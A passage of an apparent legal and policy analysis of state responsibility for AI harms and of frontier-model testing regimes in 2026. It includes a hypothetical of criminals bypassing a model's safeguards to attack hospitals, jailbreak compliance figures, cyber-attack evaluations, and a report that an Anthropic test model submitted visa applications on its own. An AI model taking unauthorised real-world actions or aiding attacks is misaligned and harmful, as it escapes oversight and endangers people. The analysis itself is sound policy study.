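### How much control is enough

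Most disputes about private groups concern the meaning of "control" in Article 8. In *Nicaragua v. United States* (1986), Nicaragua argued that the United States was responsible for killings and kidnappings by the contras, US-backed rebels fighting Nicaragua's government. The ICJ held that financing, organising and equipping the rebels, selecting their targets and planning their operations would not be enough to make the United States responsible for the killings and kidnappings. It would be responsible only if it had "effective control" of the particular operations in which the abuses took place. The Court did hold the United States responsible for its own acts, such as mining Nicaragua's harbours and arming the rebels.

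The UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia used a looser test in 1999, in the appeal of Duško Tadić, a Bosnian Serb accused of war crimes. It had to decide whether the war in Bosnia was international, which depended on whether the government in Belgrade controlled the Bosnian Serb army. The tribunal required only "overall control", which a state has if it funds or equips a group and also helps to organise, coordinate or plan its military activity, even if it doesn't direct each operation. The tribunal limited this test to organised groups with a hierarchy. For lone individuals, it still required specific instructions from the state or its later public approval.

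In the *Bosnian Genocide* case (2007), the ICJ accepted that overall control might help to classify a war but rejected it as a test of state responsibility, saying that it stretched the link between a state and the conduct "almost to breaking point". *Autonomous Cyber Weapons as AI-Enabled Digital Harms* (2026) reads the Commission's commentary as adopting the stricter ICJ standard, although the commentary leaves some judgement to each case. Antonio Cassese, one of the *Tadić* judges, replied that state practice did not support the ICJ's test. Another objection is practical, since under that test a government can arm and finance a group and avoid responsibility by staying out of the details.

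For most AI companies, the choice of test makes little difference. Suppose a defence ministry provides 80% of a developer's income and approves each of its models. If the developer's staff break into a foreign company's network on their own initiative, the state is not responsible under the effective control test. It might be responsible under the overall control test, but only if a court extended that test from armed groups to ordinary businesses. If the ministry tells the developer to break in, the state is responsible under Article 8 because of the instruction, regardless of how much control it has. Licences, subsidies, testing and large contracts are therefore not enough to make a developer's conduct the state's own.

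### The duty to take reasonable steps

Due diligence is much more likely to matter when a company acts independently of the state. The usual starting point is the *Trail Smelter* arbitration between the United States and Canada. Fumes from a private smelter in British Columbia had damaged crops and trees in Washington State. The tribunal held in 1941 that no state may use its territory, or let others use it, in a way that causes serious injury by fumes in another state. It ordered limits on the smelter's emissions. The case is famous, but its value as a precedent is limited because Canada had already agreed by treaty to pay for damage from the smelter.

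The ICJ stated a broader duty in *Corfu Channel* (1949), after British warships struck mines in Albanian waters. The Court held Albania responsible even though nobody proved who had laid the mines, because a state must not knowingly allow its territory to be used for acts contrary to the rights of other states. The Court would not presume that Albania knew about the mines merely because they lay in its waters, but concluded that Albania watched the channel so closely that it must have noticed the minelaying. Albania had time to warn the ships and did not. The Court also said that a victim state may rely more freely on inference and circumstantial evidence when another state controls the territory where the proof lies.

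*Bosnian Genocide* shows that a state can be responsible for failing to prevent acts that are not attributable to it. The Court found that Serbia had not controlled the massacre of more than 7,000 men and boys at Srebrenica, so the killings could not be attributed to it. But Serbia breached its duty under the Genocide Convention to prevent genocide, because it had exceptional influence over the Bosnian Serb forces, knew of the serious risk, and did nothing to stop them. That duty begins when a state learns of a serious risk of genocide, or should normally have learned of it, and requires the state to use all means reasonably available to it. A state with more influence has to do more, but it does not have to succeed. The Court cautioned that it was interpreting only this treaty and not establishing a general law of prevention.

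In its July 2025 advisory opinion on climate change, the ICJ said that a state may be responsible if it fails to take the regulatory measures needed to limit emissions from private companies. The opinion is good authority for structuring a claim about AI in the same way, but the underlying duty concerned the environment, and the Court did not extend it to software.

*The Attribution of Omissions* (Schmid and Erceiş, 2023) compares states' papers on international law in cyberspace and concludes that attributing a failure to act is much more straightforward than states seem to realise. When a legislature passes no law or the police ignore a warning, a state organ has failed to act, and Article 4 attributes that failure to the state. The difficult question is whether the state had a duty to act.

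States disagree about whether international law requires due diligence in cyberspace. In 2015 a UN group of government experts agreed that states should not knowingly allow their territory to be used for wrongful cyber acts, but described this as a voluntary norm. The *Tallinn Manual 2.0* (2017), a statement of the law by independent experts, treats due diligence as binding, as do France, Germany, Japan and the Netherlands. The United States has said it has not found enough state practice to support a general obligation, and Britain and Israel have also expressed doubt. The American position matters particularly for AI because most leading developers are based in the United States.

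If the duty is binding, a victim state can demand reparation and take countermeasures. These are proportionate steps to make the other state comply that would otherwise be unlawful, such as suspending a treaty obligation. If the duty is only a norm, the victim can protest, impose lawful sanctions or ask for help. The sceptical governments may also worry about complaints against themselves, since a country that hosts many of the world's servers and AI companies would face more of them than most.

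### The right to life

Human rights law gives individuals, as well as other states, a claim to protection from private violence. In *Osman v United Kingdom* (1998), a teacher who had become obsessed with a pupil shot the boy and killed his father. The family said that the police had ignored warnings. The European Court of Human Rights held that a state breaches its duty to protect life in such cases only if two conditions are met. The authorities must have known, or ought to have known, of a real and immediate risk to the life of identified people from a third party's crimes. They must also have failed to take measures within their powers that might reasonably have been expected to avoid that risk. The Court added that the duty must not impose an impossible or disproportionate burden, and found that the police had not breached it.

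This test suits a warning about a named victim better than it suits a general danger from AI. Later cases on dangerous industries are more relevant to AI. In *Öneryıldız v Turkey* (2004), the same court held Turkey responsible after a methane explosion at a municipal rubbish tip killed people who lived nearby. An expert report had warned of the danger two years earlier, but the authorities had not acted on it. The court said that states must regulate dangerous activities in advance, with rules on licensing, operation and supervision.

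*Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) argues that international law already requires states to regulate AI because AI may threaten human existence. The article accepts that the right to life binds only states, so AI companies have no duty under human rights law to guard against such a threat. To accept the argument, a court would have to apply the right to life to a danger whose likelihood experts dispute, which is very different from a known risk to one family or an explosive rubbish tip. It is easier to defend the narrower claim that a government must act when it has good evidence that a particular model endangers its population.

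Harm to people in other countries is also harder to bring under the right to life. The European Court generally applies that right only to people within a state's jurisdiction, which usually covers its territory and any places or people it controls elsewhere. Hospital patients abroad will seldom qualify. The UN Human Rights Committee, which monitors the main global treaty on civil and political rights, says, however, that states must also regulate companies whose activities have a direct and reasonably foreseeable effect on the right to life of people in other countries. Its interpretations are influential but not binding, and the United States rejects this broad reading.

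### Treaties that deal with private actors directly

Governments have sometimes avoided these uncertainties by writing private actors into a treaty. Under Article VI of the Outer Space Treaty (1967), states bear international responsibility for national activities in space, whether public agencies or private bodies carry them out. Private activities require "authorization and continuing supervision" by the appropriate state. The United States must therefore license and supervise SpaceX's Starlink satellites, although it doesn't own them. Lawyers still disagree about whether Article VI makes everything a private operator does in space an act of the state, or only obliges the state to make the operator follow the treaty. A related convention of 1972 requires the launching state to pay for damage its space object causes on the ground, even if nobody was at fault.

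The Biological Weapons Convention (1972) bans biological weapons, and Article IV obliges each party to prohibit and prevent their development, production and possession anywhere within its territory or under its jurisdiction or control. This covers private laboratories as well as the army, but the convention has no inspectorate to check whether states comply.

The UN Security Council extended this approach in Resolution 1540 (2004), which binds all UN members. States must adopt and enforce laws that forbid private groups from making, acquiring or using nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, or helping others do so. They must also secure related materials, including technology covered by treaties or national control lists, and control their export. A model that could help design a pathogen might therefore fall under the export duties if a government put it on its control list. Otherwise,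 the resolution affects AI mainly through its ban on helping terrorists obtain these weapons.

General-purpose AI appears to have no comparable treaty. The closest is the Council of Europe's Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence, which opened for signature in 2024. It covers public authorities and companies that act for them. For other companies, a state may choose between applying the convention's own obligations and taking "other appropriate measures". The convention also excludes national defence and does not oblige states to apply it to activities that protect their national security. The UN Convention against Cybercrime, which opened for signature in 2025, requires its parties to criminalise hacking and cooperate in investigations, but not to license or supervise AI developers. The European Union's AI Act regulates developers directly, but it creates no obligations for states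 outside the Union.

A treaty could not simply ban general-purpose AI in the way one bans biological weapons, which have no lawful use, because AI has hundreds of millions of lawful users as well as some criminal ones. States answer for private space launches, which are few and visible, but they would find it hard to accept a rule that made them answer for every use of AI. They could more easily agree to authorise and supervise the few companies that train frontier models.

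### A hypothetical attack on hospitals

Suppose a company in state A runs a frontier model in data centres there and sells access over the internet. Criminals in a third country bypass the model's safeguards and use it to disable the computer systems of twenty hospitals in state B, and several patients die. State A did not know the criminals, but its government had tested the model before release.

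State B would almost certainly fail to attribute the attack to A. Neither the company nor the criminals are organs of A, and A's law gave neither of them public powers. A did not tell anyone to attack the hospitals and did not control the criminals, so neither control test is met. Article 11 would apply only if A later adopted the attack as its own. Even if A controlled the company, B would have to show that supplying the model breached an obligation, because the company did not attack the hospitals.

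Due diligence gives B a better claim, although B would first have to persuade A or a court that the duty binds states in cyberspace. The harm is serious, and part of the attack ran through computers on A's territory. A might object that private criminals cannot violate B's sovereignty because only states have a duty to respect it. Most of the *Tallinn Manual* experts answered this objection by asking whether the operation would have been unlawful if A had carried it out itself, as shutting down twenty hospitals very probably would have been.

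If the company had published the model's weights and the criminals had run them on their own machines, the link to A would be much weaker. B would have a stronger complaint against the country where the criminals lived. B could still argue that A should have stopped the publication, but this would stretch a duty about the use of territory to cover the later use of a copied file.

B would next have to show what A knew and could have done. Knowledge is where government testing matters.

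| What A knew before the attack | Steps that B might reasonably expect |
|---|---|
| Models in general can help hackers | Laws against hacking, and a police force that answers requests for help |
| Tests showed that this model could disable hospital systems and that its safeguards were weak | Pressing the company to fix the safeguards, warning other states, and using any legal power to delay release |
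| The company or B had reported the criminals' accounts | Having the accounts closed quickly, saving the records, and helping B to investigate |

Testing can therefore increase what due diligence requires of A. In *Corfu Channel*, Britain had to infer Albania's knowledge from Albania's watch on the coast, whereas a test report would show directly what A's officials had learned. But Albania knew of particular mines in a particular channel, while A would know only that a model has a dangerous capability, not that someone is about to use it against a hospital. A court would probably expect A to respond to the weakness its tests had found, but not treat A as if it had known of the coming attack.

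International law limits in two ways how much a government can gain by not looking for risks. The standard in *Bosnian Genocide* covered risks that a state should normally have known about, so deliberate ignorance is a poor defence where that standard applies. Environmental law goes further. In *Pulp Mills* (2010), the ICJ held that states must assess industrial projects that may cause significant harm across a border. If a court applied this reasoning to frontier models, failing to test them could itself be a breach. This is still an argument by analogy, and most of the *Tallinn Manual* experts rejected a general duty to monitor networks for future attacks.

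Testing may also help A defend itself, because a government that tested a model, reported its weaknesses and followed up has evidence that it took reasonable steps. A government that found a serious danger and did not act on it is in the worst position. If the tests were voluntary and A had no power to delay a release, as with US pre-release testing, A could argue that it did all it could. B would reply that the legislature is also part of the state and could have created that power.

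Luo (2026) proposes to make the duty more practical by applying it through the companies that provide computing power and cloud services, which can identify customers, keep records, monitor some uses and cut off access. The state, not the companies, would bear the duty under international law, and would carry it out by regulating them in proportion to the risk. B could then ask specific questions, such as whether A required identity checks for customers who rent large amounts of computing power. The proposal would do little about a small model running on a criminal's own computer.

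Some writers think AI also complicates causation and fault. International Law Blog's *Artificial Intelligence, Causation and State Responsibility in Cyberspace* (2026) points out that opaque models make it harder to trace harm to a human intention. Intention may matter less to B's claim, because the 2001 Articles require fault only where the particular obligation does, and due diligence depends on whether A acted reasonably. Causation is a more serious obstacle if B wants compensation. In *Bosnian Genocide*, the Court declared that Serbia had breached its duty but awarded no compensation, because nobody had shown with enough certainty that action by Serbia would have prevented the massacre. A could likewise argue that the criminals would have switched to another model, and B might then win a judgment that A broke the law but receive no money for the harm to its hospitals.

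### The Minab school strike

The legal position is very different when an armed force uses a company's software. On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war against Iran, missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, next to a Revolutionary Guard naval complex. A UN fact-finding mission counted 157 dead, including 123 children, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). Iranian state media reported 168 deaths. The mission found reasonable grounds to believe that US forces were responsible.

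The US military was using the Maven Smart System, targeting and intelligence software that runs on technology from the American company Palantir. O'Connor (2026) writes in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* that Maven helped US forces strike more than 1,000 targets within 24 hours. According to EconoTimes's summary of a Bloomberg investigation, people involved in the Pentagon's internal review said that military records still labelled the school as a Revolutionary Guard facility and that Maven included it among the recommended targets. Some staff trusted the recommendations too much. Specialists in preventing civilian harm did not assess the site, which Bloomberg linked partly to staff cuts. In Bloomberg's account, Maven informed human decisions but did not order the attack. These details come from unnamed sources, and the Pentagon has not confirmed them.

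If US forces carried out the strike, Article 4 attributes it to the United States because armed forces are state organs. This holds whoever supplied the software and however much the forces relied on it. *Autonomous Cyber Weapons as AI-Enabled Digital Harms* makes the same point about AI systems that act without human approval. *Democratic Accountability for Autonomous Systems* (2026) criticises scholars who apply Article 8 in such cases. Applying it would require a victim to prove effective control over a military's own system, although the control test is meant for people outside the state. Any mistakes by Palantir could matter in a contract dispute with the Pentagon, but they give the United States no defence against Iran.

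Attribution does not by itself prove a breach. Under the law of armed conflict, attackers must do everything feasible to verify that a target is military. President Trump said in June that "nobody" had attacked the school on purpose. Even if so, Lawfare argues that a mistake does not excuse the United States if its forces failed to take the necessary precautions, such as keeping lists of protected sites up to date. Lawyers disagree about whether an honest and reasonable mistake breaches the law. But a mistake is hard to call reasonable if it came from old records that nobody checked. Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) described the use of outdated intelligence as a failure to take all feasible precautions.

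A war crime is a separate matter because it concerns the guilt of individuals. Rona (2026) stresses in *The Iranian School Strike* that some violations of the law of war are not crimes, but the UN mission thought that this one was. According to Geo News' *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran* (2026), the mission found more than negligence because US forces had failed to update their data or confirm that the building was a military objective. It concluded that they had directed the strike at the school while aware of a substantial risk that it was civilian, and it classified the attack as indiscriminate. Whether recklessness is enough for a war crime is open to dispute, and no court has ruled on Minab. The United States could owe reparation even if no individual is guilty.

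States also have duties before any fighting begins. Opinio Juris' *Symposium on International Law and Artificial Intelligence in Armed Conflict* (2026) argues that governments must take reasonable measures to stop technology companies contributing to violations of the law of war. It suggests legislation requiring developers of military AI to assess whether their products comply with the law of war from the earliest stages of design. The duty to take reasonable measures is also a due diligence duty, and it would apply to a supplier's home state even when a foreign army buys the software. Many governments accept a duty to promote others' respect for the law of war, but how far that duty extends to private companies is less settled.

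Establishing responsibility is easier than enforcing it. The mission called for full reparation to victims. Its report is not binding but could support later cases, according to The Korea Times' *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes* (2026). Iran can't simply take the United States to the ICJ, because the Court needs both states' consent. The United States withdrew its general consent in the 1980s during the *Nicaragua* case, and in 2018 it announced its withdrawal from a treaty of friendship that Iran had used to sue it.

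Responsibility towards Iran also does not oblige the United States to tell its own citizens what happened. *Democratic Accountability for Autonomous Systems* identifies this as a general gap, because a state can keep a full internal record of an attack without showing it to its legislature or the public. The UN mission asked the US government for information in June and received no answer. In October, Jason Crow, a member of the House of Representatives, asked the defence secretary for a date by which the Pentagon would publish its investigation. The Pentagon had not released the findings by 26 November.

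## Testing models and setting duties for developers

A state needs to know what a dangerous model can do before it can protect people from it or show another country that it took reasonable care. Developers usually find this out first. They choose which tests to run and publish only some of the results. A government can test the model itself, rely on outside assessors, or require the developer to report. The US federal government depends mainly on voluntary testing and pledges, while the European Union and some American states have written duties into law.

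### How Executive Order 14409 works

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026, two months after Anthropic announced that its Mythos model had exceptional hacking abilities. The testing rules in the order, which appeared in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), cover only such "advanced cyber capabilities". Officials had 60 days to set up the following process:

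1. The government develops classified benchmarks, or standard tests, of hacking ability and sets a threshold.
2. A developer may ask whether a model it is working on crosses the threshold. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the US agency for electronic spying and for protecting secret networks, decides after consulting other officials. A model that crosses it becomes a "covered frontier model".
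3. The developer may give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure.
4. The developer and the government work together to choose the partners that get early access.

The 30 days come before this limited release, which may be well before the public release. Suppose a developer plans to give a model to a group of banks and hospitals on 1 October and to everyone on 1 December. The government could start testing it at the beginning of September. From 1 October, the banks and hospitals would have two months to use the model to find and fix weaknesses in their own systems before criminals could use it to attack them.

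The order can't be read to create "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement", so a developer that skips the whole process breaks no law. But a company that thinks the NSA has misjudged its model can't sue under the order, which gives developers no rights they can enforce in court.

Because the threshold measures only hacking, it would not cover a model that was mediocre at hacking but could help someone make a biological weapon. If the benchmarks were published, developers could train their models on the questions and attackers could learn what the government fears most. But keeping them secret makes mistakes harder to catch. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, with no outside check. It proposes that federally funded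 research centres, which don't depend on developers for money, act as independent assessors, and that the government publish its criteria for trusted partners. Another assessor would use up some of the 30 days, but the federation thinks the delay would be manageable because the centres already have the staff, secure buildings and defence contracts.

The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) identifies other weaknesses in the order. Major developers might decline to take part, the definition of a covered model might be too narrow, or 30 days might not be enough time to find the risks. The order also provides no new money. If agencies collect sensitive details about every leading model, their computers become a more attractive target for spies.

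### The unpublished framework

The White House went through the voluntary framework with technology companies on 4 August but did not publish it. CBS News (2026) reported on 10 September that it was still unavailable, and Conner (2026) reported the same a month later in *The Many Open Questions*. Conner's questions include which models the framework covers, who has seen it, and whether it stops companies from sharing models with foreign governments. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, reports that a coalition from the left and right wants the framework published, and that the White House left most open-source developers out of its preview. Smaller companies have to guess at rules that the largest companies have read and can prepare for.

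The framework reportedly exempts open models, whose weights anyone can download. *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) cites three people familiar with the framework, who said it would focus on the top products of American developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic. Open models were less capable at the time, and the United States has no easy way to make a Chinese developer submit one. The government can also test an open model once it is public. But nobody can recall published weights, so testing before release matters most for these models. The exemption will be harder to defend if the gap in ability closes. *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (CNBC, 2026) had already reported in July that Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, had largely caught up with the leading American models.

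Some analysts also dispute whether the framework is really voluntary. In the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026), Conner argues that the government now decides what standards a model must meet, who gets it early and when the public can use it. His main evidence is that in June, ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department used export controls to force two Anthropic models off the market, and two weeks later OpenAI limited its new GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request. Sam Altman called this "bad news", since the company had planned an open launch. OpenAI released the model broadly only after the administration gave what Axios described as a green light in July. *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank well to the right of Conner's,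 also describes the result as a de facto licensing regime.

CNBC's sources said companies would need explicit government approval for the partners in early releases. A White House official denied this, telling CNBC that decisions on the timing and scope of releases "rest entirely with the companies".

The official is right that the order does not legally require a licence. But a company that has just watched the government take a rival's product off the market can hardly treat the next request as optional. Conner's evidence covers only two companies in one month, and OpenAI may have had its own reasons to cooperate, but it is enough to show that the government has leverage over releases and no published standard for using it. Conner accepts that a president may sometimes need to restrict a model. He wants Congress to grant a clear, temporary power to do so, with mandatory disclosure, court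 review and possibly a congressional override.

### Who does the testing in Washington

The NSA decides which models are covered, but the Commerce Department manages the reviews. The reviews have included top models from Anthropic, OpenAI and, most recently, Google, according to *Inside Trump's new AI playbook* (Curi, 2026). That list does not include Meta or xAI, which also develop frontier models.

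The department's testing office is the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), whose name uses President Trump's preferred term for AI. The office is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and began under President Biden as the US AI Safety Institute. Before the order, Anthropic and OpenAI had agreed to give NIST access to major new models before and after release. The Congressional Research Service notes that those agreements left out some frontier companies and did not provide for public reporting.

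Almost none of the findings from reviews under the order are public. The office used to publish some of its work. In September 2025, it reported that a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek had complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests when testers used a common jailbreak, compared with 8% for American models. Customers can use such a result to choose a safer product, and other researchers can try to reproduce it. According to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), the office has since stopped publishing its research, and members of Congress began asking why in August.

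Some secrecy is justified, because a detailed account of how a model breaks into a power grid would help attackers. But the office could publish which risks it tested, how long it had to test them and whether the developer fixed the problems, without revealing a method of attack. The public now can't tell a model that passed a demanding test from one that officials barely examined.

The office is also small and unstable. It receives $10 million a year, about one-eighth of its British counterpart's budget. The government hired a director in April 2026 and dismissed him within days. His replacement resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST has since also served as acting director.

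Officials at the centre now report informally to the White House. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) describes a plan, first reported by The Information, to move three senior CAISSI officials there. They would work under Michael Kratsios, the president's science and technology director, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. A White House official attributed the move to problems coordinating with the Commerce Department. Critics told ABC News that the White House might alter or mute findings to suit the technology industry, while others thought the move could bring the office more influence and money. Both could happen. Test results are of little use unless they reach the people who can delay a release, but testers who work for those people may hesitate to report bad news. The office has just given up regular publication, which would be a good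 check on political pressure.

### What British testing found

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body set up in 2023, also tests frontier models by agreement with their developers. In April 2026 it published *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, about an early version of Anthropic's Mythos. The testers had built a simulated company network that an attacker could take over in 32 steps, starting with basic reconnaissance. They estimated that this would take a human expert about 20 hours.

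Mythos was the first model to take over the whole network. It did so in three of its ten attempts and completed 22 of the 32 steps on average, while the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. With only ten attempts, Mythos's true success rate could plausibly be anywhere between about 7% and 65%. The network also had no human defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms. The evaluation is therefore good evidence that Mythos could attack a small, weakly defended company by itself, but much weaker evidence that it could attack a well-guarded bank.

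The institute can't compel a company to hand over a model, and it has already lost some access. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) reports that in September 2026 the White House asked the two companies not to share their newest models with the institute until American officials had tested them. The request reportedly came from Cairncross's office. A senior US official defended it by saying that "they're American companies" and that this was the policy for every new frontier model. This was the second time in a month that Anthropic had not submitted a model to the institute.

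Britain loses little if the delay lasts only a few days, but if it lasts until the public release, Britain can test only the version everyone else has. That version is a poor substitute because its safeguards may hide dangerous abilities that someone could unlock later. The United States would also lose a second opinion from a British testing body with about eight times the budget of its own office.

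### What testing before release misses

The timetable of Executive Order 14409 starts from a planned release to partners, so the 30 days never begin for a model that a company doesn't plan to release. A company might keep its best model to itself for months while staff use it to write code and design the next one. Such a model could be stolen or misused, and it can also cause harm by its own actions. According to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026), the first case before the government's new AI task force concerned an Anthropic test model that had submitted visa applications.

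METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* used Anthropic's internal data to study the pace of the company's research, which a test of a single finished model would not have revealed. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, and that most of the speed-up probably came from AI helping with the research. It also judged that Anthropic's August risk report had understated the acceleration.

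Readers have to take much of the assessment on trust because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic's stated reason was that the evidence could help other developers speed up. That is a reasonable concern, since publishing a faster research method would worsen the race between companies. But redacting the evidence gives the company a say in how much of the case against it the public can check.

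Embedded assessors are outsiders who work inside a company with much the same access as its employees. In October 2026 Anthropic announced that it had given six METR staff this kind of access. Anthropic can't veto their reports, but it can require narrow redactions. In November OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each organisation works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for a delay.

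| | Government review under the order | METR at Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| What the assessors examine | A model that a developer plans to release | Internal data, including the pace of research |
| When they have access | Up to 30 days before release to partners | While work inside the company continues |
| Why they have access | The developer volunteers | The developer agrees |
| What the public sees | No published results | Reports with redactions |
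| What can follow from a bad result | Officials ask for a delay, or turn to other legal powers | METR publishes its concerns |

METR can see much more of Anthropic than the order offers the government, but it can't make the company do anything. The government has other powers over companies and can keep secrets, so it has a good claim to read the passages that Anthropic removed. Congress could combine these strengths by requiring large developers to admit qualified assessors and send the assessors' unredacted findings to CAISSI. Developers would object that their most valuable research would then be stored on government computers. That objection is fair, but it is more about how the government stores the findings than whether it should receive them. Until Congress passes such a law, companies can end an assessor's access or the government's by withdrawing their consent.

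### The White House accord

Governments can find dangers through testing, but someone still has to reduce them. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of several technology companies signed a one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Under its four voluntary steps, companies are to set up "robust internal controls", review the risks internally, hire an independent external auditor to check whether the controls work, and create a board committee to consider the auditor's reports.

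The accord's signatories included Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Jensen Huang of the chip designer Nvidia, and Elon Musk, according to *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026). *‘This is a start’* (Stan, 2026) reports that Zuckerberg proposed and drafted the accord, and that Microsoft and Amazon did not sign it, although Satya Nadella and Jeff Bezos attended the White House lunch. The accord sets no penalties or timetable.

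Trump called the accord "morally binding" and predicted that the companies would be "policing each other", according to Scribner, Mills and Curi (2026), in *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*. Rugaber and colleagues point out that companies were already taking some of the steps or had promised to. Some evidence also suggests that companies will restrain themselves. The day before the signing, OpenAI halted the rollout of a new model because of safety concerns. But the accord would not have obliged a less careful company to do the same.

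Administration officials argue that the accord has more force than it appears to. Scott Kupor, who helps lead the government's AI task force, told Curi that external audits and reports to boards have serious consequences under securities law. A company that hides a bad audit from its investors may face shareholder lawsuits and action by regulators, which could discourage it from lying about its safeguards. But securities law protects investors, and a company can comply by disclosing a danger accurately and then running the risk anyway. The harm to outsiders, which is the main economic reason for the state to intervene, would remain.

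External auditing may be the accord's most useful part, if the auditors get good access and apply a common standard. The accord allows for legislation, noting that "it may make sense to codify these steps". If Congress did so, the signatories would already have accepted those duties in principle.

### The Super Intelligence Force

The Super Intelligence Force, a task force that Trump announced on 4 October, is responsible for turning these promises into policy. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads it with Kupor, the competition regulator Andrew Ferguson, and Emil Michael, an undersecretary at the Pentagon. The members include Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, according to Carter (2026), in *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*.

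The force held its first official meeting on 15 October and adopted its charter. That began a 120-day term, ending in mid-February 2027, to settle how the government should handle AI. The force commissioned a report from the president's science advisers on risks to cybersecurity and infrastructure, biological and other dual-use risks, and "model control and accountability". Clayton and Cairncross are to run a working group on the accord. By early November, the administration had still not told ABC News how it would monitor whether companies carried out the accord.

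The force also plans a system for AI companies to warn the government early about breaches, hacks, jailbreaks and similar problems. This could cover some of what testing misses, because an incident can involve a model that the company has not released. The force's leaders warned companies that they would not tolerate "delayed notification, inadequate corrective action, and a failure to take responsibility". But the first meeting did not cover any new laws or rules. Without a legal duty to report, the companies with the most embarrassing incidents will have the strongest reason to stay silent, and the government may not learn of those incidents.

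The force also has to reconcile officials who disagree about regulation. Curi reports that Bessent and Trump's chief of staff, Susie Wiles, have quietly encouraged some oversight, while Michael and David Sacks worry that regulation would slow development and reduce competition. Michael is to build the reporting system, so an official who is sceptical of regulation will help decide how much companies have to tell the government.

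### Binding duties in Europe, California and New York

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to document them, and adds duties for models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model poses such risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The developer of such a model must notify the European Commission, test the model (including by trying to defeat its safeguards), reduce serious risks, protect it against theft, and report serious incidents. These duties began to apply in August 2025, though developers of older models have until August 2027 to comply.

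Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce these duties. It can demand documents, examine a model, and require a developer to restrict or withdraw one. Developers do not need the Commission's approval before releasing a model, so the Act is not a licensing system either. It differs from the American framework mainly because its duties are published and developers can be fined for ignoring them.

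Incident reporting is a weak point. The Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* explains that the Act defines a "serious incident" only for AI systems, meaning products built for some use, and not for the models inside them. A developer could argue that an incident involving the model alone doesn't count. The Commission's code of practice, which companies may follow to show that they comply, adds some detail, such as reporting deadlines of two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure and five days for serious cybersecurity breaches. Most leading American developers signed its safety chapter in 2025. Meta refused, though its chief executive later drafted the White House accord.

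California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act took effect in January 2026. Its strictest duties apply to companies that have used more than 10²⁶ operations to train a model and have annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, follow it, and publish a report when they release a new frontier model. They must also protect employees who report serious dangers. Unlike Executive Order 14409, the law also covers models that are never released. Developers must assess the catastrophic risks of using their models internally and regularly send the state summaries of these assessments. The companies do the assessments themselves, and the state has no programme to test them.

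New York's RAISE Act imposes similar duties from January 2027. It gives developers less time to report an incident and creates an oversight office in the state's financial regulator.

| | Incidents that developers must report | Largest fine |
|---|---|---|
| White House accord | None | None |
| EU AI Act | Serious incidents, without undue delay | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
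| California | Critical safety incidents, within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | $1 million per violation |
| New York | Safety incidents, within 72 hours | $1 million, and $3 million for later violations |

The size of a fine affects whether a developer will buy an expensive safeguard. The $500 million safeguard in the earlier example is worth only $80 million to the company, which leaves it $420 million short. A developer with annual revenue of $30 billion could face a European fine of up to $900 million, so the safeguard would be worth buying if the company expected at least a 47% chance of the full fine for going without it. A single $1 million fine could never make up the difference, so the American state laws will probably be better at getting developers to disclose information than at getting them to buy expensive safeguards, unless a public violation also drives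 away customers or leads to lawsuits.

There is little evidence yet on how well any of this works. The European Commission has had the power to fine these developers for only a few months, and New York's law is not in force.

### Which developers should have duties

Each of these schemes needs a rule for deciding who is covered. The American order uses a model's capabilities, the measure most closely tied to the danger. But someone has to test a model first to find out whether it qualifies for testing under the order, and a secret threshold leaves developers unsure whether their models are covered.

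The European Union bases its threshold on computing power, which a company can estimate before training begins. A common approximation multiplies the number of weights by the number of tokens (word fragments) in the training data, and then by six. A model with 300 billion weights, trained on 10 trillion tokens, would take about 1.8 × 10²⁵ operations, which is above the European threshold but well below California's. Computing power is only a rough guide because better methods produce the same abilities with less of it. A fixed threshold will miss some dangerous models as methods improve, and may catch large models that pose little risk.

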